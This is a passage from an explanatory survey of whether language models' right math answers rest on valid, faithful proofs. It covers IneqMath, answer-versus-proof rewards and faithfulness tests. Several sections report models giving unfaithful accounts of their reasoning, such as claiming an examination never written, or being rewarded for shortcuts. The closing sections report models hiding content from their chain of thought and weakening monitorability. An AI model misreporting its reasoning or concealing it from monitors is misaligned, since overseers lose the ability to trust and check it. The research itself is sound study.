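Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, quote OpenAI's o4-mini on a problem about five positive numbers a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. The task is to find the smallest constant C for which a given inequality always holds.

abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C

o4-mini noted that the sum stays the same if every letter moves on one place, so that a becomes b, b becomes c, and so on. It concluded that the sum must be largest when all five numbers are equal. Each number is then 1, each product is 1, and the sum is 5. The right answer is indeed 5.

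The same argument fails for ab + bc + cd + de + ea, because symmetry alone doesn't show where an expression is largest. This sum has the same symmetry and also equals 5 when every number is 1, but it is about 5.56 when a and b are 2 and the other three are 1/3.

A valid proof has to cover every choice of numbers. The benchmark's own proof takes e to be the smallest of the five, which the symmetry does allow, and rewrites the sum as e(a + c)(b + d) + bc(a + d − e). Positive numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The first part is therefore at most e((5 − e)/2)², and the second is at most ((5 − 2e)/3)³. Added together, these limits come to

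5 − 5(e − 1)²(e + 8)/108,

which is never more than 5.

In another of the paper's examples, two mistakes combine to give the right answer, as they did in PaLM's proof about the bear and the squirrel. The sides a, b and c of a triangle add up to 3, and the model has to compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3. GPT-4o chose a good method but took (1/2)³ to be 1/6 instead of 1/8. With that error, its method shows only that the expression is at least 77/18, which is less than 13/3 and so too low to decide the comparison. GPT-4o then made a second mistake and wrote 79/18, which is slightly more than 13/3, so it picked the right relation. It went on to calculate that the expression equals exactly 13/3 when every side is 1, which contradicts the bound it had just stated.

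### Scoring the answer and the steps together

Both problems illustrate the design of IneqMath, Sheng and colleagues' benchmark. Math olympiad medalists wrote its 200 test problems, all new inequalities. In each, the model has to find the best constant or the relation between two expressions, rather than prove a stated inequality, so a program can check the answer. The prompt also instructs the model to give rigorous steps.

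Five language-model judges then grade each solution. One checks the answer, and the other four each look for one kind of fault: a general conclusion drawn from special cases, a logical gap, improper use of decimal approximations, or a miscalculation. A solution counts as correct overall only if all five pass it. The last column below shows the overall score divided by the answer score, which is the share of right answers with sound steps (v/A in the earlier notation).

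| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

On average, all the models in this comparison answered 43% of problems correctly and gave both a correct answer and sound steps on 5%, or about one in nine of the problems they answered correctly.

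The researchers limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution, which probably explains o3's low answer score. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7% of the answers right, too few for a useful comparison. o3's 57% may also overstate its ability, since the problems it finished in time were probably the easier ones. With a higher limit, o3's overall score leveled off at about 31%. o1's stayed at 8% whether it had 5,000 tokens or 40,000.

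Random guessing would get 8.5% of the answers right. But by the formula given earlier, Grok 3 mini had about a 70% chance of a right answer on problems where its steps were not sound. So an answer that is hard to guess at random can still be easy to find without a proof. On average, the models did better on the constants (47%) than on the relations (39%), although random guessing almost never gets a constant right and gets a relation right one time in six. A likely reason is that setting all the variables equal often gives the right constant, as it did for o4-mini.

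These results contrast with EngTrace, the engineering benchmark on which a right answer almost always meant sound reasoning. Engineering answers usually come from a chain of calculations, so a model that skips a step is likely to get the wrong number. In an inequality problem, the proof often consists of showing that no other choice of numbers does better, and a model can skip that without changing the answer.

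#### How much of the gap comes from strict grading?

Not every reader would object to all of these faults. The approximation judge rejects almost any calculation with rounded decimals, even when the rounding could not affect the result. Whether a solution has a logical gap depends on how large a step the grader will accept, and 85% of solutions failed that check on average. The judge for miscalculations agreed with people on only 71% of the solutions used to test it.

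Arguments from special cases are a clearer failure, since a few examples can't prove a statement about all positive numbers. The judge for this fault agreed with people 91% of the time. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer on 71.5% of problems but passed this judge's check on only 24%. So on at least 47.5% of problems, or about two-thirds of those it answered correctly, it reached the right answer with an argument from special cases. The same calculation for o1 gives at least 45% of its right answers. The exact figures depend on the judge, but strictness about rounding or skipped algebra can't explain them.

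The judges also passed some bad proofs, as in all four examples of judge error that Sheng and colleagues publish. In one, the solution used careful calculus but considered only the case where three variables are equal, and the judge accepted it as a general proof.

Larger models got more answers right, but their overall scores hardly rose with size. OpenAI's reasoning models improved between releases: 13% of o1's right answers had sound steps, compared with 57% of o3's. This fits Arkoudas and Batzoglou's view that the gap shrinks in the best models. When the researchers told o3-mini which theorems a known solution used, its overall score rose by up to 11 points, which suggests that part of its difficulty was finding the right theorems.

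In 2025, the research group Epoch AI had mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. They found that the model had wide knowledge but often relied on an informal hunch where a mathematician would want a proof. Their review gives no error rate, but it describes the same habit on harder problems.

### Tests that ask for a proof

When a problem already states the conclusion, the whole grade depends on the proof. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 such problems (52 at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 at undergraduate level) and gave ten reasoning models one attempt at each. The study shows how well models that score highly on answers can write proofs, but it cannot show how many right answers came with bad proofs, because these problems have no separate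 answer to score.

In 2025, two models that scored the same on final answers differed widely in how many problems they could prove. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combines scores from competitions where only the final answer counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, at its high-effort setting, tied at 85%. On Guo and colleagues' problems, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 59% and 59.5%, while o4-mini proved 21%. The problems differ, and the effort settings may too, but no one could have predicted a gap that large from the answer scores.

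Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so it graded its own proofs along with the others. The researchers found that its verdicts agreed closely with human ones. Where they differed, Gemini was usually stricter, and might, for example, reject a proof for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it.

Guo and colleagues sorted the faults into ten types, including circular reasoning, neglected boundary cases and hidden assumptions, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous. Telling the models to watch for particular faults did not solve the problem. Gemini and o1 did better on the undergraduate problems than on the junior high school ones. Some of the undergraduate problems ask for proofs of textbook theorems, which the models may have seen in training. Recall can therefore help with proofs as well as with answers.

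#### Olympiad scores since 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports flawed logic and unjustified assumptions in language models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model averaged less than 25% of the points, though that result was soon out of date.

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad had six problems, each worth seven points. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on these problems, in which a proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited it, and three past olympiad medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in its maker's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a system for running a model on long tasks. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, so a proof score depends on how researchers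 run the model as well as on the model. Across the two systems, none of the 18 runs that the report classes as "sub-frontier" solved Problem 3.

Nvidia's Nemotron system took part officially in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the contest's graders marked its work. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), it scored 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold medal cutoff. The graders gave full marks for four proofs and one point each for the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Two model-based evaluations had credited both proofs. The system kept searching after the deadline and found another proof of Problem 6, which a panel of mathematicians gave four points out of seven.

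The best models can write complete proofs for very hard problems, but judges can still credit proofs that experts reject. Expert graders may also be biased when they know a machine wrote the proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one way to avoid this bias. The organizers of the Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian university competition, mixed AI-written solutions with the human ones without telling the graders.

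### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time (*The New York Times*, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Lean checked the AI's proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Nobody had an answer key for the problem, and Lean tests every step, so the proof could not rest on a guess. This rules out the claim that language models can only imitate the look of a proof.

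A published Lean proof doesn't show how often a model's proofs are valid, however, because laboratories usually say little about the attempts that failed. If a model wrote 1,000 attempts and Lean accepted one, the published proof would be just as valid as if Lean had accepted all of them. The model also couldn't earn credit in Lean with a shortcut, as it can when a program checks only whether it wrote "C = 5". The same model could therefore prove a famous theorem in Lean and still answer an inequality problem by setting all the variables equal.

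Research proofs can be hard to assess without a machine check. The First Proof challenge, set by mathematicians, asks AI systems to solve research problems without mathematical help from people. Scientific American reports that OpenAI posted ten solutions after its models had worked for a week with feedback from human experts. The company's chief scientist thought six had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians then pointed out possible gaps in the work.

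### Does rewarding right answers teach valid steps?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. A model writes many solutions, gets a reward for the good ones, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reward that is easiest to compute depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches C = 5 by symmetry gets the same reward as a complete proof.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as giving feedback on each step, and needed less human labeling. But getting correct steps required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with right answers, their best method reduced the share containing a reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

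#### The argument that answer rewards are enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that answer rewards favor valid reasoning anyway. Their proof concerns GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes a group of solutions to each question. Each solution gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

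Let p be the share of solutions with valid reasoning. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does, which corresponds to g in the earlier sections. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the average advantage is therefore

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for invalid reasoning.

If valid reasoning is more likely than invalid reasoning to reach the right answer (α > β), valid reasoning has a positive average advantage and invalid reasoning a negative one, so training should make valid reasoning more common. This is a weak assumption, because a complete and valid solution almost always ends in the right answer.

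But an average over all invalid solutions can hide a shortcut that works well. Suppose a model solves a problem in three ways, with the shares and success rates below. The average reward is 0.43, and its standard deviation σ is about 0.495.

| Kind of solution | Share of solutions | Right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 10% | 100% | +1.15 |
| Argument from special cases | 30% | 90% | +0.95 |
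| Failed attempt | 60% | 10% | −0.67 |

The theorem holds here, since the two invalid kinds of solution together have an average advantage of about −0.13. Yet training rewards the argument from special cases almost as strongly as the valid proof. Both become more common as failed attempts become rarer, and the valid proof gains on the argument from special cases only when few failed attempts are left. If that argument always gives the right answer, the valid proof never gains on it. Once the failed attempts are gone, every solution earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Wen and colleagues accept that answer rewards may reinforce invalid reasoning when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

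Their own training run resembles this example. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with a published recipe called DAPO, and used a small DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. After 180 steps, the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, right answers increased faster than the share of them with valid reasoning. That share rose steadily from the start of training, so rewarding right answers was also improving the reasoning, but slowly.

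#### Counting an answer only if its reasoning is right

Wen and colleagues also wanted to settle a dispute about what this training adds. Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Earlier work found that a base model without this training catches up with the trained version when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already write.

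With many attempts, however, even a numerical answer becomes easy to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model makes G attempts and D of them meet both conditions, then

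CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose that five of ten attempts have the right answer and two of those also have valid reasoning. Pass@3 is 92%, but CoT-Pass@3 is 53%.

By this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff. The base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its Pass@K. Training made less difference on two easier sets of problems, and none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

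The judge had only 8 billion parameters, although the researchers ran it several times on each chain of thought and checked some of its verdicts by hand. It also marked incomplete reasoning as incorrect, so part of the trained model's lead may come from writing out more steps. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that rewarding correct answers improves only a model's answers and not its reasoning. It agrees with *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, in which models learned from answer rewards to reason step by step when the training data was suitable.

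#### Rewarding the proof instead

DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular to train models by rewarding correct final answers. The company's later paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), argues against relying on these rewards because a right answer can come from flawed logic or lucky errors, and many problems have no final answer to reward. It reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often approve proofs with obvious flaws.

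Shao and colleagues instead train a judge and reward proofs that it accepts. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The judge learned to predict these scores, with a smaller reward the further its score was from the expert's. The original problem could still recur in the judge, which could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. They therefore trained a second judge to check that the faults the first one reported were real. The second judge's average rating of the first judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's scores stayed equally accurate.

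The model that writes the proofs also grades them. Its reward is 0.76 times the judge's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for honest and accurate self-assessment. A valid proof that the model rates as valid gets a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the model correctly describes the flaws, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Before this reward was introduced, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws.

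DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a long search, in which it wrote dozens of proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score that year was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own judge.

The results show that rewarding proofs works, but they don't show that rewarding final answers would have failed. Shao and colleagues did not compare their model's proofs with those of the same starting model trained on final answers with equal computing power. They also started from a model already trained on reasoning in mathematics and code.

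In the theorem from Wen and colleagues, the difference α − β drives training toward valid proofs. If a judge's verdict replaces the answer check, α becomes 1 − r and β becomes f, where r is the share of valid proofs the judge rejects and f is the share of invalid proofs it accepts. The difference is then 1 − r − f. With an answer check, it is about 1 − g when α is close to 1. Before the division by σ, a judge therefore gives a stronger push than the answer check when r + f is less than g.

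On IneqMath, g was about 0.70 for Grok 3 mini. DeepSeek-V3's error rates as a judge in QEDBench add up to about 0.52, so it would provide a better training signal than an answer check on problems like those in IneqMath. On problems where a right answer is hard to reach without sound steps, g is much lower, and an answer check, which also takes less compute, may do better.

But a model can learn to write the kind of invalid proof that the judge accepts, just as it can learn to set all the variables equal, and f will rise as it learns. Shao and colleagues respond by retraining the judge on new proofs that a single check might misjudge. They label these proofs automatically by running many checks and using the second judge to confirm any faults. Nemotron's two one-point proofs show that a judge can still miss faults that expert graders find. If Lean is the judge, f is zero as long as the formal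 statement matches the problem, but someone has to write that statement correctly for every training problem.

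## Does the written proof show how the model reached its label?

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is faithful, meaning that the model used it to reach its label. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, which we can't determine from the text alone.

### Four ways to answer "True"

In each cell of this table, a model gives the right label to the question about Fae the cat.

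| | Faithful proof | Unfaithful proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid proof** | The model works out that Fae is a carnivore and therefore not herbivorous, and answers "True" for that reason. | The model remembers that cats eat meat and settles on "True", then writes out the gold proof. |
| **Invalid proof** | The model wrongly assumes that mammals are not herbivorous, writes this down, and answers "True" because of it. | The model sees "not herbivorous" in both the query and the context and settles on "True", then writes that mammals are not herbivorous to justify it. |

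All four get full marks if only the label is scored. If the proof is scored instead, the bottom row fails, but the two valid proofs get the same score. A model with a perfect proof score could therefore still have reached every label by recall or a shortcut.

Paired questions can distinguish the two valid proofs. If the rule about cats becomes a rule about cows, a model that relies on memory will still answer "True" and have to invent a step to support it.

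A valid proof supports its conclusion however its author found it, and mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it. A reader who only wants to check the conclusion therefore doesn't need the proof to show how the model reached its label. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on other questions or find out why it failed on this one.

### Editing or cutting a step

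Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a step and checking whether the label changes. In the Fae proof, they might change "Carnivores are not herbivorous" to "Carnivores are herbivorous", delete everything after it, and let the model finish. If the model now answers "False", its label depends on that step.

If the model still answers "True", the result is harder to interpret. The model may have determined the label before writing anything, or it may have detected that the altered sentence contradicts the context and used the real rule instead, as a careful reasoner should. A stronger model is more likely to detect the planted error, so this test can make it look less faithful than a weaker one.

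The edit can also spoil the test. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this. An edit may change only one claim and, by default, at most a fifth of the step's wording, and it must not hint at the new answer. The researchers record how the answer should change before they query the model. Either a program or two independent validators must approve each edit before anyone sees the result. Even then, Shukla and colleagues treat a changed answer as evidence, not proof, that the model used the step.

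Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stopped the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If adding more sentences no longer changes the answer, the later reasoning is probably post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was settled.

Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be post-hoc without being unfaithful, and vice versa. Suppose a model can do two hops without writing anything. It will answer "True" to the Fae question no matter how early the researchers cut off the proof, but the proof may still describe the same two hops the model did internally.

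A simpler version of the test compares the model's answers with and without a chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this comparison is a poor measure of faithfulness. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without it when they already had a strong belief about the question, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

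### Planting a hint

Another test adds a clue to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In one version, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now very old, but researchers still use the method.

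The test needs one run with the hint and one without, because an explanation need not mention a hint that had no effect. If adding the hint changes the label but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation omits part of what caused the label.

Logic benchmarks can contain such clues by accident, like the word "not" in some ProofWriter questions. A model that used this clue and then wrote an ordinary proof would be unfaithful in the same way.

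### Asking the question in reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompts to induce it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one attempt, it reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, so it can't be south of somewhere in the Southern Hemisphere.

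When then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, even though the same argument leads to "yes". In one of these attempts, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. If the model had based its first answer on the hemispheres, it should have answered "yes" here too. The first argument is therefore a likely example of valid but unfaithful reasoning.

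The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On similar questions, the model's share of "yes" answers was at least five points away from the expected 50%.
- The model did worse on the question whose right answer went against this preference.

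| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs, from a version limited to 1,024 tokens of thinking. The rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The version with the lower limit often declined to answer for lack of information, while the one with the higher limit sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no".

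The lowest rates are weak evidence of how often these models are unfaithful. About 2% of the questions were still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than enough to account for a rate of 0.04% or 0.37%. The test can also miss unfaithfulness, because it can flag a pair only if the model gets one of the two questions wrong at least half the time. A model that knew every fact would score zero even if it chose each answer before writing any reasoning.

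Some of the flagged pairs may also have arisen because the wording of a question affected which facts the model recalled. Models often gave different facts in the two answers, such as two release dates for the same film. But in 18% of the flagged pairs, a typical model changed its argument without changing its facts. The researchers also trained probes on a model's activations, and the probes partly detected its preference for "yes" or "no" before it started to reason.

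Faulty recall would be less of a problem on a logic benchmark, because the context contains the facts. Researchers could ask a model whether Fae is herbivorous and whether Fae is not herbivorous, then compare the two proofs as well as the two labels.

#### An examination that never happened

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied right answers to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. One asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

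2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

The answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an example for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 and found that it failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upward, but it had written no such examination. A proof has to rule out every choice of numbers for each of those n, for example by showing that any solution would lead to an endless series of smaller ones.

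After reviewing the flagged answers by hand, the researchers found shortcuts like this in 13 of Claude's 69 right answers without extended thinking and 5 of 114 with it. They found them in 3 of 79 right answers from DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 from DeepSeek R1. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged many more of Claude's answers (24 of 69 and 26 of 114), so the exact rates are uncertain.

These proofs are clearly invalid, but it is less clear that they are unfaithful. If Claude jumped from one failed case to a general claim, the text accurately records a bad inference, except where it claims a "careful examination". Arcuschin and colleagues reply that Claude and R1 recognized the steps as illogical when asked about them in a separate chat. That shows the models could spot the fault, but not that they had a better reason for the answer. When Claude tried 13 of these problems again, twice each,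 17 of the 26 solutions contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. That low success rate suggests Claude was guessing rather than relying on a valid proof it hadn't written down.

### How much do the words matter?

If a model uses its written steps, replacing them with bad ones should lower its accuracy, but several experiments found a surprisingly small effect. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues found that worked examples with invalid reasoning raised models' scores almost as much as valid examples did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models may have learned only to write out their steps, and the steps they then wrote may have been valid.

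Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes, some with correct reasoning traces and others with traces from unrelated problems. The models trained on unrelated traces did about as well as the others, even though a trace about a different maze can't explain how a model solved the one it was given.

The text a model writes before answering can sometimes help it even when the text is meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained models to write a row of dots before answering. The models solved two hard algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when they answered immediately. Each extra token, even a dot, lets a model do more computation before it answers. But the models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training.

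More recent models can benefit from filler without such training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition math problems without writing any reasoning. It got 45% right without filler and a modestly higher 51% when the prompt included filler with no mathematical content, such as a list of numbers.

An improvement from writing out steps does not prove that the model followed the argument in them, though this evidence does not show that written steps are usually irrelevant.

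### Errors that lead nowhere

Reasoning models write long chains of thought with many mistakes. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to divide 1,260 chains of thought into steps, link each step to the earlier ones it draws on, and judge whether the reasoning steps were correct. They then followed the links from each erroneous step to see whether a final answer depended on it. The table covers AIME competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

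| Model | Questions | Erroneous steps | Not linked to the answer | Linked to a right answer | Linked to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
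| GPT-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The first six rows are reasoning models. On average across those rows, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. Pooling all their errors gives an unlinked share of 82.8%. The pattern also appears outside reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unlinked share of any model on AIME, though it had the lowest on GPQA.

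Trying an idea and dropping it when it fails does not damage the final argument. Lee and colleagues see the weak connection between errors and answers as a sign of unfaithfulness, but they also checked by hand 30 of the errors that had no marked link to an answer. Of these, 40% belonged to an approach that the model had abandoned, and the model had explicitly corrected another 33%. A further 10% followed from an assumption that the model later rejected, as in a proof by contradiction. Another 10% did have a link, which the annotation had missed.

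A proof can therefore contain errors that the model later abandoned and still be both valid and faithful. If the model tried a wrong approach, a faithful record should include it. A proof with the failed attempts removed might be easier to check but would show less about how the model found the answer. This is another reason to score the final argument separately from the search, as Tong and colleagues do.

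The 6.0% of errors that fed into a right answer are more worrying. In these cases, the written argument depends on a false or unsupported step, and the model may have found the answer in some other way. GPQA's four options make a lucky right answer more likely. The size of this group is uncertain. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator for DeepSeek-R1's AIME answers, the unlinked share hardly changed, but the share linked to right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. Also, in a hand check of 153 steps that the judge had marked wrong, 30 were fine.

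The links also come from the meaning of the text, so they may not match how one step influenced another inside the model. To measure that influence, the researchers hid a step from two of the models and recorded how much their predictions for a later step changed. These measurements predicted the written links no better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. An erroneous step could still have affected the answer without a written link to it.

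### Deduction that stays off the page

A model can also reason validly without writing the reasoning down. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that its layers carry out forward chaining. This shows that a small network can reason this way, but not that training will produce one that does. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which a classifier recovered the links between proof steps from a language model's internal activations on questions like ProofWriter's.

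The best models of 2026 can solve difficult mathematics problems without writing out their working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes by the same measure.

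Models' ability to reason without writing will probably keep growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the changes were faster than they had expected.

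When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their chain of thought, recent models succeeded more often than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

A question like the one about Fae takes a person less than a minute. If the strongest models can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that take a person 40 minutes, many of them can probably answer short logic questions that way too. A written proof may then accurately describe how the model reached its label, or it may be an explanation composed for the reader, and a proof checker would give both the same score.

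Unwritten reasoning also makes a bad proof score harder to interpret. One model might do both hops internally and write only "Fae is not herbivorous", while another guesses and writes the same sentence. PrOntoQA's valid accuracy would count both proofs as correct, and its strict accuracy would count both as incorrect. Either metric would be wrong about whether one of the models reasoned validly, and no other way of scoring the sentence could distinguish them. The share of questions with a valid written proof can therefore be higher or lower than the share that the model answered by valid reasoning.

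A valid proof certifies its conclusion, and a program can sometimes check every step. In those cases, Arcuschin and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that it is right. But their warning is fair when the proof is used to certify the model.

Benchmark makers could test whether a model needs its written proofs by running the same questions three times: with no text before the label, with filler as long as a proof, and with a proof. Suppose a model gets 60% of labels right with no text, 65% with filler and 95% with a proof. Ignoring chance variation between runs, the content of the proofs made the difference on at least 30% of the questions. On the others, the model may have used its proof or ignored it. If it scored 95% all three times, the experiment would give no evidence that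 it needed its proofs. The three scores are more likely to differ on problems that require long proofs, such as ProofGrid's proofs of several hundred lines, because fewer models can solve those problems without writing anything down.
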